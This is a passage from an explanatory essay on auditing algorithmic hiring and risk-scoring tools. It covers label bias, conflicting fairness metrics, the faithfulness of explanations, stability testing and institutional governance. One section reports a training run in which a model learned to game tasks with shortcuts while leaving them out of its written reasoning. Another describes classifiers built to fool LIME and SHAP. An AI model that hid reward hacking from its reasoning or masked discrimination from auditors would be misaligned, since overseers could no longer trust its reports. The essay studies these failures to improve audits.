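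Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but the simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which would not be available in advance. For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new models, each to predict a different label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

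| Label | Black share of highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label alone nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But the patients selected for illness accounted for less of the total cost, so that label is worse for finding expensive patients.

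Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

Counting chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for conditions such as diabetes and anaemia also showed that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

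To find a fault like this, an auditor needs a second outcome that the developer did not use as the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* prompts this search in hospital models by asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers can also compare labels before they build the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a measure called AEquity on the health-cost case and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. Someone still had to collect the alternative labels for this comparison.

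The choice of inputs can make a poor label worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the health-cost case from that angle. The checklist gives the example of a stroke-risk model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict strokes. These inputs aren't relevant to strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care and so may be more likely to receive a diagnosis.

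In the hiring case, the auditor could ask for performance reviews or records of who stayed in the job. These exist only for people the employer hired, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that supervisors' ratings have their own biases. Comparing two flawed labels can still be informative. If the model ranks group B much lower when trained on interviews than on job performance, the supplier has to justify its choice of label.

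### Preparation code written by AI

Language models now write much of the code that prepares data, including the code that filters it and selects inputs. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) tested nine models and found that the pipelines they wrote included sensitive attributes in 88.3% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 71.2% for Gemma 3 27B to 98.6% for CodeGemma 7B, both small open models well behind the best current systems.

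The paper treats any use of a sensitive attribute as bias. Flagging such use is helpful where the law forbids it, but a low rate of use would not have shown that the pipelines were fair. The health-care algorithm excluded race and was still biased. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that other data can carry the same information, as when a person's number of previous offences reflects biased policing. Auditors also need the sensitive attribute to compare groups. The supplier can keep it in a file separate from the model's inputs.

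Another risk is leakage, which occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, for instance because the code averages over all the records before splitting them. The model then does better in the test than it will in use. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several pipelines written by AI agents but does not estimate how common it is. Benchmarks may not reveal such problems to a buyer. For example, MLE-bench sets agents prediction tasks from competitions but does not test whether their pipelines meet regulatory requirements, according to *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026).

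### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

The supplier can give an auditor its old CVs and its code, but not the training data for the general-purpose language model it used to build the ranking tool, because the model's developer keeps that data. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data. An independent auditor typically has to rely on documentation, and an outside researcher can only send inputs and study the outputs. Some developers release more, but even a model that anyone can download may come without its training data.

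Documentation is the easiest evidence to obtain. It may list the types of source, the languages, the date of the newest material and the filters the developer applied. An auditor can check these statements for consistency and may catch a false one, for example if the model can recite a document published after the stated end date without searching for it. But an auditor cannot tell from a summary such as "publicly available web pages" whether the data include a particular CV or how many people from group B a filter removed. If the auditor has no other evidence, they should record the data as unexamined, even if they found no fault in the summary.

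A membership test tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. For a passage of n tokens (words or parts of words), x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, the average loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Models tend to have a lower loss on passages from their training data. They also have a low loss on predictable writing, and CVs are full of stock phrases, so the auditor has to compare each passage with similar ones that were not in the data.

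Even a good test can mislead when few of the documents tested were in the training data. Suppose that a test flags 80% of the CVs that were in the data and 5% of the rest. If 100 of 10,000 CVs were in the data, the test would flag 80 of them and 495 of the others, so only 14% of the flagged CVs would have been in the data. The auditor may not know the 5% figure, because estimating it requires CVs known to be absent from the data. CVs written after the model's release are certain to be absent, but their dates and job titles differ from those of older CVs, and the test might be detecting their age. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

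The owner of a dataset can get a firmer answer by planning ahead. Suppose a careers website generates 1,000 random strings of characters, publishes one on its pages and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures a new model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer did not train on those pages, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, so that result would be strong evidence of training. Any other result is only weak evidence against it, because the model may have trained on the pages without retaining the string. Similarly, word-for-word reproduction of a long, unusual passage is strong evidence that the model trained on that text, provided that the passage was not in the prompt or in search results, but failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that the model did not. The text may also have reached the model through a copy on another website.

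A model's behaviour is the least direct evidence about its training data. If a model scores CVs lower when they carry names common in group B, the auditor has found a problem and should next test the model properly for fairness. But the cause could be too few texts about group B, prejudiced texts, or the developer's later training on human ratings. Asking the model what it trained on does not identify the cause, because its reply is generated text, not a record of its training data. The supplier can narrow the search by running the same CVs through the original language model and its ranking model. If the gap appears only in the ranking model, the likely source is the supplier's data or training, which the auditor can inspect.

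## Testing a model for fairness, explanations and stability together

After checking the training data, an auditor can run the ranking model on CVs and study its scores. Often one specialist tests a model's fairness, another its explanations and a third its stability, sometimes on different data. But the results depend on one another. A model that passes a fairness test may fail it after the supplier retrains the model on the same data, and an explanation may be true only of the version that the auditor tested.

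### How auditors measure fairness

Suppose the tool gives each applicant a score, S, and recommends everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Let Ŷ be 1 if the tool recommends an applicant and 0 otherwise. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would do the job well and 0 otherwise. The simplest measure of fairness is the selection-rate difference,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B),

where P(… | A) is a probability within group A. It compares the same rates as the impact ratio, but by subtraction. The two measures can point in different directions when selection is rare: rates of 2% and 1% are only one percentage point apart, but their ratio is 0.5. Neither requires evidence of who would do the job well.

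Measuring a hiring tool's error rates requires evidence of which applicants are suitable. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool recommends, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1). A tool has equal error rates, also known as equalised odds, if each rate is the same in both groups. Employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have performed, so an auditor may have to estimate these rates from a sample of applicants who took a separate skills test.

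Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration in the health-care case. Here, calibration means that applicants with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to. A related measure, predictive parity, requires the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in both groups. A tool with calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off, because the two groups' scores may be spread differently above it.

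### Why the measures conflict

Take n applicants from one group, and let p be the share who would do the job well, known as the base rate. The tool recommends np(1 − FNR) suitable applicants. For each of them, it also recommends an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by n(1 − p), the number of unsuitable applicants, gives

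FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ (unless the tool produces no false positives or recommends no suitable applicants). The table shows this for 1,000 applicants from each group, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
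| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get a recommendation as one from group B. The supplier could remove this gap by recommending 160 unsuitable applicants from group B instead of 40. But then only half of the recommended applicants from group B would be suitable, compared with 80% of those from group A, and recruiters might learn to distrust the tool's recommendations for group B.

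Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain the dispute over COMPAS, in which ProPublica and the tool's developer had each measured a real property of the same scores. She studied 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The tool was roughly calibrated. With a high-risk cut-off of 4 or above on its ten-point scale, it also satisfied predictive parity, the measure its developer had used to defend it. But its error rates differed by race across the range of cut-offs. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal PPVs and equal FNRs would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high, partly because the tool also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who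 reoffended.

The conflict also arises in the scores themselves, before any cut-off is applied. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: calibration, equal average scores across groups for suitable people, and equal average scores across groups for unsuitable people. They proved that a scoring method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

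Equal selection conflicts with calibration too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that if two groups have different base rates, either their average scores must differ or those averages must miss the true rates by different amounts. In the example, the base rates differ by 0.3, so if the tool gave both groups the same average score, it would overrate group B relative to group A by 0.3.

The base rates may be wrong. If the supplier's label is biased, as it was in the health-care case, the equation describes a conflict between measures of the wrong outcome. Correcting the data by formula can also make the result look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites research by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The result seemed fair by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10%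 remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

### How much room the conflict leaves

Most auditors do not insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined what happens if auditors accept small gaps. On five real datasets, the researchers found many models with nearly equal FPRs, FNRs and PPVs, even when the groups' base rates differed moderately. Such models were often easier to find when the decision-maker had few places to fill. If the base rates are 0.30 and 0.25, and the PPV and FNR are the same as before, the FPRs are 8.6% and 6.7%. An auditor who tolerates a gap of two percentage points would pass this model, although the first group's FPR is nearly 30% higher than the second's.

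This is consistent with the impossibility proof. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly equal fairness measures require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues show that some realistic cases meet these approximate conditions. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the example's 15-point gap is much harder to tolerate.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness a model has to distribute among the measures. Their result covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group:

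imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)].

Imbalance is a weighted average of the gaps between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. MSE is the average squared error of the scores, and the bracket is group A's share of suitable applicants minus its share of unsuitable ones. In the example with two groups of 1,000, group A makes up 71% of suitable applicants and 38% of unsuitable ones, so the bracket is 0.33. If the MSE is 0.15, the total is 0.049. Reducing the MSE to 0.10 reduces the total to 0.033.

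A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and a repair that reduces accuracy increases the total. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on benchmark data, many repairs mostly made such exchanges. The terms in the equation can be positive or negative, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. A model with a total near zero can still be unfair, so an auditor needs to see each gap.

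Some researchers avoid the conflict by changing the problem. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated, but requires equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. It shows that some scores can satisfy both requirements. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule, the designer can choose a rule that leads to both equal error rates and equal PPVs. This result is theoretical, so an auditor would need evidence that real applicants respond in that way.

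### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If a recruiter asks why an applicant scored 0.72, the supplier might provide a feature attribution, which estimates how far each input raised or lowered the score. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods that work with almost any model. LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data, records the new scores and fits a simple formula to them. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the other inputs. Both methods produce estimates, so an auditor has to test them.

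One test uses a model simple enough for the auditor to know the right answer. In *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods*, Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal (2022) trained a type of logistic regression on 1,338 US health insurance records. The coefficients of such a model show what each input contributes. The model used age, body mass index and number of children to predict whether a claim would exceed $6,000, and its formula could vary between four regions. The explanation methods LIME and SHAP both got the order of importance and the size of the contributions wrong. Occasionally they also showed an input lowering the prediction when it had raised it, or the reverse. These errors are surprising for a model with three inputs, but the researchers kept only 5% of the records, about 67, for testing.

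Most models have no such answer key, so auditors change the inputs and watch the output. Suppose an explanation attributes an applicant's score of 0.72 mainly to their Python experience and little to their university. The auditor deletes each from the CV separately. If the score falls to 0.70 without Python and to 0.51 without the university, the explanation is not faithful for this applicant. If explanations are faithful across many CVs, deleting the inputs they rank highest should change scores more than deleting inputs at random.

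This test can mislead because a CV with no university may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary CVs. Replacing the university with another one is usually better than deleting it. The test can also miss inputs that substitute for each other. If either of two certificates is enough for a high score, deleting one doesn't change the score, even though the model relies on them. The auditor should therefore delete some inputs in pairs.

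*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) applies a perturbation test to explanations of discrimination. The researchers measured how severely a model discriminated, changed the inputs given as causes in an explanation, and measured again. On census data, severity was initially between 17 and 20 on the study's scale, and the difference after the change ranged from 2.3 to 17.2. Some explanations evidently covered much more of the cause than others. The researchers' method produced more robust explanations than LIME in over 78% of cases.

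Auditors can also compare explanation methods. If LIME attributes a score mainly to employment gaps and SHAP attributes it mainly to job titles, the supplier needs to check further before giving the applicant either as the main reason. Agreement between the methods doesn't prove the explanation is correct, because both rely on how the model responds to altered inputs and can produce the same error.

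Developers can manipulate a model's explanations to hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race alone, but LIME's explanations gave irrelevant inputs as the main reasons. SHAP was harder to manipulate, but it also produced misleading explanations. An auditor should never accept an explanation as proof that a model ignores group membership, and should test the model's outcomes directly.

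Access to a model's internals does not remove the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines methods that alter a model's internal activity to locate the part responsible for an answer. The researchers planted extra pathways in language models so that an alteration could produce the expected answer by the wrong route. In GPT-2, a small, early model, 92–96% of one method's successes on a gender task worked mainly through a planted pathway. A new check for these false successes scored 0.86–0.93 on some types of pathway but only 0.58 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

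### What a language model leaves out of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The supplier's tool might write a paragraph about each CV and then give it a score. The paragraph is easier for a recruiter to read than a feature attribution, but it is a faithful explanation only if it mentions whatever determined the score.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can make written reasoning less faithful. In a small training run, separate from any production model, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high mark without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

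According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. The exact figures may not apply to larger models or other kinds of training. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

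The hiring tool could develop the same fault if the supplier penalised it for mentioning employment gaps. To check, an auditor could add a gap to each of 200 CVs and compare the scores and the reasoning before and after. If the gap noticeably lowered 80 of the scores but the reasoning mentioned it in only 50 of those cases, the model would have left out a known cause in 30 of 80 cases, or 37.5%.

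### Measuring stability

A claim that a model is stable means little unless it specifies which changes the model should withstand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 44 requirements for audits of this kind. The claim should identify the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the changes it will face and what result is acceptable. For the hiring tool, the claim might be that rewording a CV without changing its content alters the recommendation for no more than 2% of applicants. The auditor should also list what the test excludes and justify each exclusion.

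| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, layout or file format of each CV | The model and the applicant's qualifications | Share of applicants whose recommendation changes |
| The random seed used in training | The data and the training method | Spread of accuracy and fairness results across the retrained models |
| The mix of applicants, such as a new region or occupation | The model | Loss of accuracy in each group |
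| The choice among equally accurate models | The applicants | Share of applicants on whom the models disagree |

A random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the model's initial settings and the order in which it processes the data. Changing only the seed shows how much of a result is due to chance in training. In some experiments, the seed also determines which records go into the test set, so the auditor cannot separate the effect of that selection from the effect of chance in training.

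Two equally accurate models can treat many people differently. Suppose two versions of the ranking model each make the right recommendation for 900 of 1,000 applicants. They agree on everyone if they make the same 100 mistakes, but disagree on 200 people if none of their mistakes overlap. In general, two models with an error rate of e can disagree on up to 2e of all cases. A supplier that picks one of them at random may be leaving the recommendations for a fifth of the applicants to chance, and overall accuracy would not reveal it.

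If one of several equally accurate models has a smaller gap between groups, the supplier can choose it without losing measured accuracy. But the supplier should check that model's gap on new applicants, since the fairest of twenty models on one test set may have come first partly by chance.

Owotogbe and colleagues also want auditors to use more than one kind of test when one is not enough, and to trace selected failures through the data, the model and the surrounding software. If a change of file format alters a score, for example, the fault may lie in the parser, and retraining the ranking model would not fix it. Under their requirement for external components, the supplier's auditor should state how limited access to the underlying language model restricts what the auditor can conclude about the ranking tool.

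The requirements come from 74 earlier studies and a survey. The researchers kept answers from 128 practitioners, who agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their ratings. That is modest support, because few people would object to general statements such as a call for good data. The researchers invited 1,720 people, and fewer than one in ten responded. The researchers have not yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

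### How one test can change the meaning of another

Tests for fairness, explanations and stability place conflicting demands on a model. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes fairness as requiring a model's behaviour to stay the same when a protected characteristic changes, and robustness as requiring it to stay the same when the environment changes. Explanations depend on the output responding to some inputs and not others. For instance, a supplier that trained its model to ignore small changes of wording might make it ignore the difference between "led a team" and "joined a team".

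An auditor can detect some of these effects by retraining the model several times and running every test on every version. The figures below are invented.

| Version | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Most important input | Group A recommendations changed by rewording | Group B recommendations changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.84 | Years of experience | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.82 | Years of experience | 3% | 4% |
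| 3 | 88% | 0.77 | Time since last job | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.83 | Years of experience | 3% | 5% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.78 | Time since last job | 3% | 8% |

Two of the five versions fail at a threshold of 0.8. A fairness auditor who tested only version 1 would still pass the model, and so would one who averaged the five ratios, which gives 0.81. The two failing versions also rely most on the time since the applicant's last job, and rewording affects group B more in both of them. Together, these results suggest that the model sometimes learns to penalise employment gaps, which are more common in group B. The supplier can investigate this possible cause. Three auditors who each tested a different version might not have connected the results.

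Explanations can change between versions of a model even when scores do not. If years of experience and years since graduation rise together, one version may put most of the weight on experience and another on graduation, with almost identical predictions. In Bhaumik and colleagues' insurance model, the variance inflation factors for age and BMI were 7.5 and 7.8, so overlap with the other inputs made the variance of each coefficient seven to eight times what it would otherwise have been. An auditor should therefore be cautious about an explanation that ranks age above BMI, even if it describes the current coefficients correctly.

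The hardware used for a test can change its results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes a GPT-2 test that was run again with the same code on a different graphics processor. Several detection scores changed by up to 0.21, which is two-fifths of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while others agreed closely. Because of these changes, the researchers reported only averages over many configurations. An auditor who wants others to reproduce a result should record the hardware as well as the code and the seed.

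Some fairness repairs do survive retraining. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) tested a method that penalises a model during training for treating similar people differently. The experiment compared no penalty with moderate and strong ones on two small datasets, using five seeds for each setting. On both datasets, a stronger penalty consistently reduced the average unfairness score. But on one dataset, the strong penalty lowered average accuracy in one type of model and made it vary more between seeds. The seeds controlled both the model's initial settings and the choice of test records, so the experiment does not establish which caused the variation.

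A repair may also fail on slightly different data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) describes a tool that infers a diagram of causes and effects from the training data, then searches for similar data on which the repair works much less well. If it finds any, it warns the developer. Someone still has to judge whether applicants like those in the new data are likely to appear.

Other repairs improve fairness but make decisions less stable for one group. Suppose the supplier lowers the cut-off for group B from 0.60 to 0.55 to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, leaving aside whether the law allows it. Rewording a CV can move its score by up to 0.02 in either direction. If 60 of group B's 2,000 applicants score within 0.02 of the old cut-off, and 240 score within 0.02 of the new one, the share whose recommendation could depend on wording rises from 3% to 12%. Selection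 rates would be closer, but a stability test that combined both groups would understate the new problem by averaging group B's results with those of 8,000 applicants from group A. The auditor should test stability separately for each group, before and after the repair.

Equal error rates between groups do not guarantee equal explanations. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) compared gaps in error rates between groups with gaps in the model's explanations for those groups. The error gaps accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in the explanation gaps. A model could therefore make mistakes equally often for two groups while relying on different inputs for each.

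### One score or several pass marks

A buyer who receives all these results may want a single number. The usual method is to convert the results to a common scale and take a weighted sum. The table compares two hypothetical tools this way, with weights of 0.4 for fairness and 0.3 each for explanations and stability.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 95 | 78 |
| Explanations | 90 | 76 |
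| Stability | 40 | 75 |
| Weighted score | 77.0 | 76.5 |

Tool 1 has the higher total, although its recommendations are much less stable. If the buyer required a total of at least 75, both tools would pass. A tool with perfect marks for fairness and explanations would pass with a stability mark of only 17. If the buyer required at least 70 for each property, Tool 1 would fail. A geometric mean, which multiplies the marks instead of adding them, penalises weak results more heavily. With the same weights, it gives Tool 1 72.1 and Tool 2 76.5. A very high mark can still offset a low one under this method.

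Bhaumik and colleagues propose rating each measure separately as green, amber or red. The average gap in error rates between groups is green below 0.1 and red above 0.2. An explanation method is green if it gets the direction of no more than about 10% of contributions wrong, and red if it gets more than 20% wrong. In their insurance model, both accuracy measures (0.83 and 0.91) were green, but the overlap between age and BMI was red, as were two statistical tests of the model's assumptions. A buyer who saw only a combined score might not have learned that those assumptions had failed.

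Even when each measure has its own threshold, a measure can itself be an average that hides a large gap. The framework's error-rate measure averages the gap in false positive rates and the gap in true positive rates (the share of suitable people whom a model selects). In the earlier example, the false positive rates were 20% and 5%, and both true positive rates were 80%. The measure is 0.5 × (0.15 + 0) = 0.075, which is green, even though unsuitable applicants from one group were four times as likely to get a recommendation. The auditor should set a limit for each error rate.

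Single scores have advantages, however. A public body choosing among thirty products cannot easily compare thirty sheets of traffic-light ratings, and a published formula shows how much weight each property received. Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*, call for independent fairness ratings that buyers could use as a condition of purchase. They expect standard assessments to help small companies compete with large ones. Their ratings would apply to each stage of development, from requirements to use, so buyers could still see some detail. They also note that tolerance for bias varies between applications and regions, which makes it hard to justify one set of weights for every product.

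A good model that must meet several pass marks can also be rejected by chance. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.79 fails a threshold of 0.80 that a nearly identical tool passes. And if the groups' base rates differ, it may be impossible to achieve equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration all at once, whereas a weighted score at least permits a compromise.

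A buyer can combine the two methods by setting a minimum for each property that matters, then using a weighted score to rank only the tools that meet every minimum. This still leaves out any property that nobody tested. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) found in *Who is Responsible?* that many safety benchmarks for generative AI cover bias and toxic language, but few cover privacy or the failures of whole systems. A "responsibility score" based on the available benchmarks would therefore mostly reflect bias and toxic language.

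Before setting the minimums, the auditor should check that a model could meet them all. The equation for the false positive rate makes this easy. If the two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, their false positive rates must differ by 15 percentage points. A five-point limit on that gap would therefore reject every such model. The employer would have to accept a larger gap, allow the PPV or FNR to differ between groups, or ask for a more accurate tool. For example, if the PPV were 0.95 in both groups and the FNR stayed at 0.2, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%, within the limit.

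## Auditing the institution that uses the model

A hiring tool that meets all of the employer's minimum requirements can still do harm if recruiters misread the scores, nobody acts on complaints, or the supplier changes the model without notice. A governance audit examines the procedures that should prevent this. The auditor asks who is responsible for each decision, who can stop a release, where complaints go, what suppliers must disclose, and whether staff carried out the organisation's written controls.

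| Question | Evidence | A test in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each decision? | Minutes, job descriptions, interviews | Ask two managers separately who chose the cut-off, then check the minutes |
| Who can stop a release? | Release logs, written powers, interviews | Find the last update that someone delayed or refused, and see what happened next |
| How do complaints and incidents travel? | Complaint files, incident logs, emails | Follow ten complaints from the applicant to whoever could repair the fault |
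| What must suppliers disclose? | Contracts, test reports, update notices | Compare the updates in the software log with the notices the employer received |
| Did staff carry out the written controls? | Signed checklists, system logs, original data | Repeat a sample of the checks and compare the results |

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Minutes record what a committee decided, which may differ from what staff did. People in interviews may describe the procedure as it should work. A log can show that a manager clicked "approve", but not that the manager read the test results. Re-performing a control, which means repeating the check from the original records, provides the most direct evidence.

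Suppose the employer's policy requires a compliance officer to compare the groups' interview rates before each software update. The auditor should start from the software log, because a folder of signed approvals contains only the updates that someone approved. If the log lists twelve updates and the folder holds nine approvals, three updates have no record of a check. The auditor can recalculate the interview rates for the other nine. In a larger organisation the auditor would have to take a sample. Even if 30 randomly chosen checks are all sound, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

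Written rules and daily practice often differ. Utrecht's audit office found that the city had a policy for the responsible use of algorithms but implemented it weakly. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) lists the causes: staff applied internal guidelines inconsistently, they mostly failed to follow up and monitor risks, and the city council received only general information. Auditors also need a complete list of an institution's systems to draw a fair sample. The audit in Deventer found that the city had no such list of its algorithms and AI systems, according to Gemeente Deventer's *Bestuurlijke reactie rekenkamerrapport AI* (2025).

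These gaps would matter more if courts came to rely on audits. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 "high-impact" uses. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against established standards. A judge who deferred would need to know that the dossier accurately described what the agency's staff had done.

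### Three lines of defence

Many large organisations divide risk control into three lines of defence. The operating teams that build or use a system form the first line and manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff form the second, writing the rules and checking that the operating teams follow them. Internal auditors form the third, examining the other two and reporting to the board so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress the findings. In the hiring case, recruiters and their managers would be the first line, the compliance officer who compares interview rates would be in the second, and an internal auditor would repeat some of those comparisons.

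The argument for this arrangement is that the three parties have different knowledge and incentives. Recruiters know most about how they use the scores, but they are also under pressure to fill vacancies. The compliance officer is not under that pressure but may come to trust familiar colleagues and stop questioning them. If that happens, the internal auditor can report it.

Banks widely adopted the three lines of defence model, but it did not prevent the failures of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had promoted a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. Operating teams may also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. In 2020 the Institute of Internal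 Auditors, the profession's international body, dropped "defence" from the name and put more emphasis on cooperation between the lines.

AI adds a further difficulty because all three lines may rely on the same test report from a supplier. The auditor should ask what each line examined for itself. Counting objections also helps. If compliance staff reviewed forty releases and never delayed one, the releases may all have been good, or the staff may have had no real power to object.

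### The AstraZeneca audit

For *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based AI audit with an external auditor in 2021. Such an audit compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles set in advance. The main difficulties were familiar problems of corporate governance, such as applying one standard across decentralised departments, deciding which systems the audit should cover, and measuring whether the audit had improved anything.

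Mökander concludes that such audits can help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks, despite significant conceptual, technical and institutional limits. The evidence comes from a single company, which also funded the research. Along with the funding, the company provided three years of access to its staff and documents, which an independent critic would have struggled to obtain.

Dependence on outside suppliers limits this kind of audit, because a company can show its auditor only what it has. If a drug company buys a model, it may have a contract, a manual and a summary of test results, but no training data and no power to make the supplier answer questions. The auditor can still examine how the company chose the supplier, whether it tested the model on arrival, and what it would do if the model failed. The findings would then cover how the company bought and used the model,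 but not the model itself. A buyer that wants more access or information from the supplier has to negotiate for it before signing the contract.

### How call screeners changed a model's results in Allegheny County

Even an auditor with full access to a model cannot infer an institution's decisions from the model's scores. Researchers have studied this closely in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and screeners see this estimate for reports that the county may lawfully dismiss (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

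The first version displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", although a screener could still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval.

For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners saw and did, using data on 11,802 reports. Screeners paid attention to the tool. After its introduction, the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for reports whose correct score made investigation mandatory rose from 58% to 71%.

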